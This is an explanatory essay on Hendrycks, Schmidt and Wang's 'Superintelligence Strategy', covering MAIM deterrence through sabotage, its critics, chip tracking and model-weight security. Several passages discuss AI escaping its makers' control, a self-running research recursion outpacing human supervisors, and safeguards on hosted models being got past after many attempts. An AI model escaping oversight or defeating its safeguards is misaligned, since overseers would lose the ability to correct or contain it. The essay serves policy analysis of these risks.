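# "Superintelligence Strategy" by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: deterrence, nonproliferation and the security of model weights

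## What the paper argues and why it expects states to act

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on how governments should handle artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Its best-known argument, which draws on the Cold War, is that great powers can deter one another from using AI to seize dominance because each can sabotage the others' AI projects before they succeed. The authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which an attacker can expect devastation in return. They also want the great powers to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, an aim that even rivals can share.

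When the paper appeared in March 2025, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Schmidt, whom the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists as Google's former chief executive, had run the company from 2001 to 2011. Hendrycks was still the Center's director that September, when he and Adam Khoja, a researcher there, answered the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Schmidt took over the rocket company Relativity Space in 2025, and NASA chose it for a Mars orbiter mission in June 2026, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Ex-Google CEO's Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*. Wang now runs one of the projects that the paper's proposed deterrence regime might constrain. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in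 June 2025, and he is now Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*.

The paper has a standard version and a longer expert version. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the expert version on the preprint server arXiv on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April.

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The authors think a state could reach it through an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation of AI. The term does not cover human researchers who use AI to speed up their own work. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them, and the necessary chips, can run the model and alter it. Rogue actors are terrorist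 groups and small pariah states, as opposed to great powers.

### The threats, and three strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues see three dangers: rival states, terrorists and loss of control. A sudden advance in AI could upset the balance of power between states and make war between great powers more likely. A lack of skill has often held terrorists back, and an AI that can do the work of an expert virologist or hacker would make up for it. Loss of control could happen without an enemy. People might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they cannot take them back, or someone might release an AI agent that nobody can stop. A recursion, in which AI systems do AI research themselves, could also outpace its human supervisors.

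These dangers call for different remedies, so "Superintelligence Strategy" does not rely on deterrence alone. A threat to disable data centers may restrain a government that owns some, but it would not deter a terrorist cell that has already downloaded a model.

Before setting out their own plan, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismiss three others that had supporters in early 2025. One is to impose no restraints. Its supporters oppose mandatory tests for weapons-related abilities, would sell AI chips to any buyer, and favor publishing the weights of advanced American models, because they think AI helps defenders more than attackers. The authors reply that this gives dangerous capabilities to rogue actors and adversaries, and they do not regard it as a serious national security strategy.

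"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues against a voluntary moratorium, under which states would stop development either immediately or once a model showed a hazardous ability, such as skilled hacking. Militaries want exactly the abilities that would trigger the halt, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without a robust way to detect and block violations, and they present deterrence as a way to build one. So the objection does not extend to a pause that states can enforce on one another.

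The last plan the paper rejects is an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a crash program of this kind in 2024. The aim, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, would be a strategic monopoly, in which one state completely dominates all others, including those with nuclear weapons. They object that the project could not be hidden and that China would not wait for it to finish. Satellites would spot a giant computing site in the desert, and the site would be open to attack. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, this one would have a rival able to see and strike it, so trying to win security through dominance could instead provoke a confrontation.

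The authors' alternative has three parts, modeled loosely on Cold War policy. Deterrence uses the threat of sabotage to discourage great powers from bidding for dominance. Nonproliferation is meant to keep AI chips and the weights of dangerous models from rogue actors, much as states restrict access to fissile material. Competitiveness covers what a country does to stay strong in the meantime. The authors recommend that the United States make AI chips and drones at home, bring AI into the armed forces, and write laws to govern AI agents. The competitiveness proposals have drawn little of the dispute over the paper, and most of them would make sense to a reader who rejects MAIM entirely.

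### From recursion to dominance

The case for deterrence depends on the prediction that a great power would rather attack a rival's AI project than let it succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues base this prediction on a chain of conditional claims, and a reader can accept the early ones and still doubt the later ones.

The chain of events would start with a lab building an AI that can do the work of a world-class AI researcher without supervision. People of that ability are scarce and take decades to train, but the lab could copy the AI as often as its chips allow. The authors imagine 10,000 copies working around the clock and suppose that together they move only ten times faster than human research, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. It is sensible to assume a speedup far smaller than the number of copies, because copies that share one stock of chips must still wait for their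 experiments to finish, and many would duplicate one another's work.

If each generation of AI is better at designing the next, and the gains do not soon level off, the process could end in superintelligence. If the gains do level off soon, rival states have less to fear. A tenfold speedup that lasts a month, for example, delivers less than a year of ordinary progress, which would not worry a nuclear power much.

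The next claim is that superintelligence brings military supremacy. Hendrycks and Khoja give as examples advanced defenses against ballistic missiles, new kinds of drones, and cyberweapons of sweeping destructive power. Missile defense is the clearest reason for a nuclear state to worry. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still hit back, and a near-perfect missile defense would remove both that ability and its owner's reason not to strike first. But they put more weight on the rate of invention than on any one weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else could answer them, and its rivals would fall further behind each year, turning its lead in AI into a strategic monopoly.

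Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state watching a rival start a recursion faces a threat to its survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the result. A rival that keeps control may gain the power to dictate terms to everyone else, while the consequences of losing control would spread beyond the rival's borders. Promises of peaceful use would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which they say would take no comfort from American assurances. They add that even allies of the state running the recursion would be alarmed that it might lose control.

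A government that waits until its rival has superintelligence may no longer be able to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect states to act against a rival's project while it is still under way. Their theory of deterrence by sabotage depends on this expectation.

In this dilemma, the fear of domination makes sense only if one state can pull far ahead, but the fear of lost control does not depend on the size of the lead. An AI that escapes its makers is dangerous to other states whether those makers led by five years or five weeks. Refuting the claim about dominance would therefore remove much of the argument, but not all of it.

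### Would one state pull far ahead, and would others notice?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney first attack the claim about dominance. They observe that from 2022 to 2025 the United States led China by only about six months, while capabilities advanced at "a digestible pace". If that pattern holds, no state will get the sudden and decisive lead that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of. A follower might also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Even a state that lags in AI could protect its nuclear forces well enough to survive a first strike and retaliate, in which case superintelligence would not amount to world domination.

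Hendrycks and Khoja answer that we can infer little from a short lead once research runs by itself. The first state to unlock a recursion could scale up its research enough to leap to superintelligence and leave the others behind. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued more precisely that the gap in capability is what endangers a state, and that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability when progress accelerates.

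The paper's tenfold figure shows how this would work. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another at the ordinary pace of progress, then begins a recursion that moves ten times faster. Six months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader began the recursion, but the leader has since added five years' worth of progress at the old rate. The countries are still six months apart in time, but the gap between their systems has grown tenfold.

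The arithmetic is sound, and it is a good answer to anyone who infers from a six-month gap that no state can dominate. But it assumes that the speedup lasts the full six months. If the gains run out after two, the leader stalls while the follower keeps advancing, and the gap shrinks again. The calculation also does not show whether five years of extra progress would defeat a nuclear arsenal. On that question, Hendrycks and Khoja say only that sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether", and Wildeford and Delaney say only that adversaries could "likely" harden their forces. Neither pair works through a case in detail, so their dispute over nuclear forces rests on what each expects to happen.

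Hendrycks and Khoja fall back on the argument that waiting for proof is too dangerous for governments. They write that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. A state, they argue, should not stake its security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This is reasonable advice for a cautious government, but it is weaker as a prediction, because a cautious government also has reason not to attack a nuclear power over something that may never happen.

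The second, related doubt comes from Wildeford and Delaney, who question whether governments would understand the stakes in time. To risk a war, officials would need to be highly confident that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, not just accept that superintelligence is possible in theory. Custom also discourages an attack, because most people see training an AI model as a normal, legitimate business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage.

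Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it anyway, even when little is at stake. They say that many American national security analysts already understand the argument, and that it would be rash to assume Chinese analysts do not. As for custom, they argue that norms follow strategic realities, and give the example of mutual assured destruction, which would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930.

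This answers part of the objection, because it makes it likely that states will watch one another's AI projects and prepare the means to damage them. But political leaders would decide whether to use those means, and they would have to weigh an uncertain loss of power against the immediate danger of retaliation. We cannot infer their choice from an agency's standing mandate to spy. Hendrycks and Khoja also offer no evidence of how widely officials in either country share their view.

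Events in late 2026 have strengthened the first step in the argument more than the others. In November, after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model, Wang wrote that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". Lichtenberg reports that Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of recursive self-improvement without constraints. The forecast is notable because Wang heads a major lab, but he also co-wrote the paper, so his support for its premise is hardly independent. He gave no figure for how much faster research would go. He listed practical know-how and experimentation among the remaining obstacles, and the need for experiments could keep a recursion much slower than the number of AI copies working on it suggests.

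Wang also denied that such a future is inevitable, and pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go toward serving customers instead of toward AI that improves itself. His post had more than eight million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly both demanded a response from the country's leaders. It is now harder to argue that governments will miss the stakes because nobody has told them. But Favreau and Kelly were calling for action on American companies, and public support for restraining domestic labs does not imply support for attacking another country's labs.

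## How deterrence by threatened sabotage would work, and where critics say it fails

Hendrycks and colleagues start with espionage, because a state has to know about a rival's AI project before it can act against it. Intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building, and their government decides whether it is an ordinary commercial project or a bid for dominance. If the government sees a bid for dominance, it tries to disable the project, beginning with the mildest method that might work. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls any such attempt a maiming attack.

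Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the methods as an escalation ladder, ranked from least to most hostile. The lowest step is spying. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a model's training. Overt cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply come next, followed by physical strikes on data centers, which they think would probably be unnecessary. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down. It also makes later threats more believable, because the attacker has already shown that it will act.

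A government has less reason to start a superintelligence project if it expects rivals to sabotage the project before it pays off. The threat deters only if the government cannot protect the project, and Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that for now it cannot. No current defense would protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. So large a site would also be hard to cool, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A government might eventually protect its project, but it could lose its lead in the meantime.

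Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten one another with sabotage without any treaty, and they propose several ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger conflict. They would build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Inspections, perhaps with help from AI, would let them tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots. They would also avoid hardening their projects against sabotage, since a rival could see that as a drastic escalation.

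### A threat to strike first

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state strikes first, whereas a nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that critics are wrong to require reliable retaliation or a way to identify the attacker, because a government can fear for its project without knowing who might sabotage it. "Superintelligence Strategy" draws the distinction less clearly, and its conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response".

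They also hold MAIM to a lower standard than nuclear deterrence, which has helped prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM would only have to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states could build a more stable arrangement.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organization RAND, bases an objection to MAIM on this difference in timing. He argues that the Cold War peace depended on both sides knowing that neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes to keep order. The objection is serious because MAIM's reasoning changes what a nervous leader should do. An American president who was unsure of Soviet intentions could wait, since enough missiles would survive an attack, but a leader who accepts the reasoning behind MAIM has to worry that waiting will mean losing the chance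 to act.

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that states would also have to choose to remain vulnerable to sabotage. The superpowers were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons mainly because physics makes missile defense difficult, and neither had to agree to this. The American AI industry is large, partly redundant and mostly privately owned, so the US government would struggle to keep all of it open to attack even if it wanted to.

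Fear of retaliation could also deter a state from carrying out a maiming attack. Mueller expects nuclear arsenals to discourage large strikes on American or Chinese infrastructure, but he thinks subtle or limited attacks would fall below some uncertain threshold for a nuclear response. If he is right, states can believably threaten only the attacks near the bottom of the escalation ladder, which do the least damage.

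In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for each step of the sequence, assuming the United States leads and China makes the threats. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence at 70%. If China believed this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would mount attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The combined probability is about 25%. The inputs are one researcher's judgments, but the calculation shows that the full sequence can be improbable even when each step is more likely than not.

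### Would sabotage do more than delay?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that covert sabotage would not be enough to stop a rival's AI project. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that shares the paper's alarm and favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Abecassis points to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, which probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware might be even less vulnerable, because it varies in make and is spread across many sites and operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. Developers also watch training closely and can return to a saved copy if someone spoils a run. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, which he concedes are a small sample, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged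 each other covertly, but both kept making progress at a slower pace.

Stuxnet's limited reach does not show what an attacker could do openly, because the worm's makers wanted to stay hidden. Mazarr doubts that an open attack would work either, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might not need to hit them all. Delaney observes that computing power for AI is still highly centralized, and that even a suspicion of hidden tampering could keep a state from trusting its own models with military work.

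Abecassis's broader argument uses a standard distinction between two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response, even if the act succeeds. MAIM starts as denial. If sabotage only delays a project that may bring world dominance, a determined government will accept the delay and carry on. Its rivals would then have to threaten punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and such threats carry a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

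Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in a RAND commentary of March 2025. They argued that a state is about as badly off if it gives up an AI program as if the program is sabotaged, since it loses the program either way, so it might as well continue and hope to keep it.

A threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing only if sabotage would leave it worse off than holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that supporters of an AI race seem to have in mind. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Now suppose that a rival which is not racing threatens to sabotage a lone racer. If the sabotage succeeds with probability *p* and leaves the racer with a score of *s*,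 racing scores 4(1 − *p*) + *sp* on average, while holding back scores 3. The threat therefore deters only if *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *s*). The RAND authors assume that a sabotaged state ends up where restraint would have left it. In that case *s* is 3 and *p* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If sabotage instead leaves the state with 2, the threat works when the sabotage is more likely than not to succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but sabotage would have to leave a state worse off than holding back for any numbers in the same order.

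A state that calls off a recursion keeps its data centers and can go on selling services from them, so it would sometimes be worse off if it continued and lost them to an attack. The RAND argument is strongest against quiet sabotage that spoils a training run but leaves the hardware intact, and Mueller's point about retaliation suggests that governments would be most willing to use this kind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. Even if a rival were determined to race no matter what, threats against the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, would still give it a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it kept fortifying its project and refusing to negotiate, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call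 "sober next steps".

Hendrycks and Khoja's defense is sensible, but their claim is more modest than the original. "Superintelligence Strategy" said in 2025 that under MAIM no power would dare attempt an outright grab for a strategic monopoly, although it also said that the stalemate "postpones" superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that no state would race at all costs against such a response, but they spend most of their reply explaining how threats would slow and expose such a race. The next steps, which they leave unspecified, look much like the move toward punishment that Abecassis predicted.

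Slowing a rival may be enough in some cases. A country six months behind would need to delay the leader by about six months to catch up, provided that the follower's own work continued. This holds even if the leader's research was running ten times faster than normal. But the follower will find it hard to keep working without interruption when both sides can use sabotage. If the leader retaliates and delays the follower by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same.

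### Red lines that a rival can cross by degrees

A deterrent threat usually has a red line, an act that would trigger it. In the nuclear case the red line is obvious, because a missile launch happens at a definite moment. The leading candidate under MAIM is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks expects would take months and be visible enough for rivals to disrupt.

Abecassis thinks this line is too blurred and comes too late. A lab can move from research that AI speeds up to research that AI does alone through many small changes, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. The lab need not even intend to automate its research, since a model that is very good at programming will probably be good at AI development too. The model's makers can also extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. A state that waits for the recursion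 itself may have almost no time left to respond.

On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be. Even so, nobody has brought down the American power grid. According to Mueller, some vagueness may be preferable because an opponent who knows exactly where the line is also knows how close it can safely come.

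The power grid example shows that a vague threat can deter, so red lines need not be precise. But it doesn't answer the objection about salami slicing. A nationwide blackout is a single event that everyone would notice. When a lab hands a little more of its research to AI each month, no single event forces its rivals to decide whether to respond. A rival may well tolerate each change, as Abecassis fears, or attack over one that its target thought was routine.

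Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show that a state has crossed a line. This fits poorly with their view that MAIM does not depend on knowing who the attacker is. Developers whose training run fails may blame a software fault. Even if they find proof of sabotage, they may not learn which government objected, or to what. An attacker who wants to send a message has to identify itself, and then loses the protection from retaliation that secrecy gave it.

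Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, both of which are easier to monitor than research methods. But his rule would block advanced AI altogether, including uses that "Superintelligence Strategy" would preserve. Hendrycks and Khoja do allow for earlier lines once states can verify compliance, so the two sides disagree more about how much AI development to give up for an earlier line than about where the line could go.

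### What rivals can see

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI argues in its critique that this is circular, because the threat applies when a rival crosses a red line, but without inspections nobody can tell whether it has.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's progress. The first is a false alarm. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was rushing toward superintelligence. Sabotage would then start a needless conflict. The second is missing a real breakthrough and responding too late. Arnold thinks the second danger makes the first more likely, because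 officials who fear missing a breakthrough will be tempted to act on thin evidence.

His main example of a missed advance is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less on it than American companies spent on their leading models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. Spies who count chips and data centers can therefore misjudge what a rival's scientists can do with them. Arnold adds that the United States alone has at least a dozen advanced AI developers, many working at several sites, and that progress could be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow.

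DeepSeek's success is good evidence that better algorithms can invalidate an estimate based on hardware. It is less clear that a recursion could escape notice in the same way, since thousands of AIs working around the clock need a great deal of computing power. Yet from outside, a data center where AIs do research may look much like one serving customers. Satellites can find the building, but learning what the chips are doing would require access to the project or its records.

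Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that critics blame MAIM for a danger it is meant to reduce. In their view, without agreed escalation ladders and inspections, frightened states would attack anyway, with less warning.

The strength of this reply depends on whether states would attack anyway. If they would, an organized system of threats is an improvement, even with bad information. If most governments would otherwise hold back, a doctrine of preparing for preventive attacks makes false alarms more dangerous. Mazarr thinks the evidence points to restraint. He says neither country's leaders seem to expect a sudden moment of defeat, and he repeats the warning from his commentary with Rehman and Mueller that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

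### Resilience, and the talks of 2026

In 2026, RAND researchers proposed alternatives that would reduce the damage a rival could do, rather than preserve that threat to encourage restraint. In April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI by its adversaries. They want the country to be able to withstand whatever happens during the AI race, rather than to win the race or slow it, much as nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made the Cold War more stable.

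Under Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the reverse of MAIM, and would watch each other closely. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries, so he relies most on resilience.

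Mazarr's plan rests on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single step that lets one country dominate. James Fearon gives this view some support in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that even a near-perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. But if a sudden leap did occur, protected projects would be harder for anyone to stop, and Mazarr acknowledges that a single profound threshold could change his assessment. Protection is also expensive, and Mueller notes that partial protection may achieve little because an attacker can target the remaining weak points.

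The two approaches would work badly together. Frelinger and Mueller see a resilient AI industry as a way to prevent war, while Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as confirmation of hostile intent if a rival hardened its AI projects and also refused to be open about them. If the United States followed the RAND advice and China reasoned as Hendrycks and Khoja do, an American effort to make war less likely could look to China like preparation for a bid for dominance.

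Avoiding that kind of misreading requires communication, which the two governments began to establish in 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that a September summit had led to a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included it.

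The incident channel provides a small part of what MAIM requires. If a large training run failed during a crisis, one government could ask the other whether it was responsible. But these accounts do not mention inspections or which kinds of project either country would act against. The Chinese phrase about human control could become the basis for a red line against recursion if both governments agreed that it applies to research inside AI companies as well as to weapons.

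## Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states

Threats of sabotage influence what a government chooses to do. Hendrycks and colleagues consider rogue actors too unpredictable to deter this way, so they want to limit what these actors are able to do. Deterrence between great powers also partly depends on these limits, because an extremist group with a large stock of AI chips could start a dangerous project of its own.

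Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival powers to cooperate because no government gains when terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. During the Cold War, the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China to limit the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical arms. After the Soviet collapse, it helped secure Russia's poorly guarded weapons material through the Nunn–Lugar program.

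### Why attackers may have the advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would restrict it if it favors attackers and the attacks could be catastrophic, which they think is true of AI in biology and in critical infrastructure.

"Superintelligence Strategy" illustrates the biological threat with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. An AI could guide a similar group through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it. Pathogens copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a pandemic long before anyone develops a treatment. The paper adds that by early 2025 some AI systems without bioweapons safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. These results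 suggest that lack of knowledge is becoming a weaker barrier, though they don't prove that a novice could grow a virus in a lab.

Power and water companies may leave software flaws unfixed for years because their systems cannot stop running or because the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one such flaw. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes how hackers could switch digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. The paper accepts that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much less exposed.

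Cybersecurity experts quoted by Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, think familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risks from language models. Their view is more convincing for the Chrome browser than for an old water plant, where attackers have an advantage because maintenance has been neglected. Money and regulation could reduce that neglect, but a comparable fix for a new pathogen is harder to see.

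Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about published weights because nobody can recall them. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and close a customer's account. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards or train the model further on virology papers. Users may also find ways to improve the model after release, giving it abilities that its makers never tested.

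### Tracking the chips

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes controls on chips (compute security), on model weights (information security) and on the hosted models that the public uses (AI security). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect any single measure to fail sometimes, so they recommend using many at once.

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Sellers would need a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centers and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. Satellite images would reveal undeclared sites. Officials would verify the disposal of obsolete chips.

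Changes to a chip's firmware, its most basic software, could add further checks. A chip could estimate its location by timing signals from several landmarks. It could also stop working unless it regularly received cryptographic approval, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

The location check would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to identify the country. It could expose a shipment diverted to a pariah state, but not a terrorist cell using chips in a country where they are legal. Hendrycks and colleagues justify chip controls by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its benchmark scores. This is a good reason to think rogue actors could not train a leading model themselves, but that matters less if they can download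 one, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

American chip controls in 2026 have mostly targeted China rather than terrorists and rogue states. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that American tracking would encourage China to track its own chips for shared safety, but China has less reason to copy a system it sees as aimed at itself. Enforcement is also incomplete. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with the company's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*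 (2026).

### Guarding weights and hosted models

Information security covers model weights and research ideas. According to a RAND (2024) study of how to protect weights, they are an attractive target because they combine the results of costly chips, data and algorithms in one file. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could skip that expense and would need only the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal, and enough chips to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

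Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect a model's weights with several layers of defense, so that one failure does not expose them. Some of their advice is basic, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, locking unattended screens and closing the blinds during internal presentations. They also recommend least privilege, meaning that only people who need the weights for their work can access them. RAND's study shows how a company could apply this without stopping research. Most work with a model does not require free access to the weights, so staff can use the model through interfaces that resist copying.

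Firewalls do little against an employee who already has access. "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that some staff might leak weights because they believe in unrestricted technology or think AIs themselves should be free. Others might act under pressure. For example, officials in a researcher's home country might refuse to let them leave after a visit until they reveal confidential ideas. Under the strategy, companies would run insider-threat programs to spot such risks early. They could also announce, truthfully or not, that they had hidden backdoors in their weights, to make thieves wary of using stolen copies.

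Governments would help by sharing what their security agencies know about hackers' methods and by requiring penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes loosening anti-discrimination rules that limit background checks, and circulating information about dismissed employees judged to be serious security risks. Circulating this information could help a company avoid hiring a known leaker, but it could also let one employer's mistaken suspicion end someone's career in the industry, and the paper suggests no way to appeal.

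Even if the weights were well secured, dangerous capabilities could spread in other ways. A later RAND report on protecting research insights finds them "far harder to contain" because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Competitors can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies said that China-based companies were doing this to leading American models, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. If a company then published the weights of its new model, terrorists could obtain some of the original model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights.

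AI security is meant to stop people from misusing models that companies host. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and install circuit breakers, which interrupt the model when its internal activity relates to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past their safeguards. Customer checks would let a verified virologist ask questions that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test the safeguards, since much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes presuming developers partly responsible if someone uses their AI to cause major harm, rather than licensing them. This would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards.

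These safeguards depend on the company keeping the model on its own computers. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that detecting misuse "has gone out the window" with cheap models that run on local hardware.

### Would the security target stop North Korea?

Hendrycks and colleagues call for enough security to stop well-financed terrorist groups and ideological insiders. This requires more than standard corporate security but less than a defense against a superpower's best hackers, which they consider implausible for a lab to achieve.

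RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels that can be used to measure the target, each based on the attackers it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made attacking the lab a priority. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the study without choosing a level, but level 3 is the closest match to its target.

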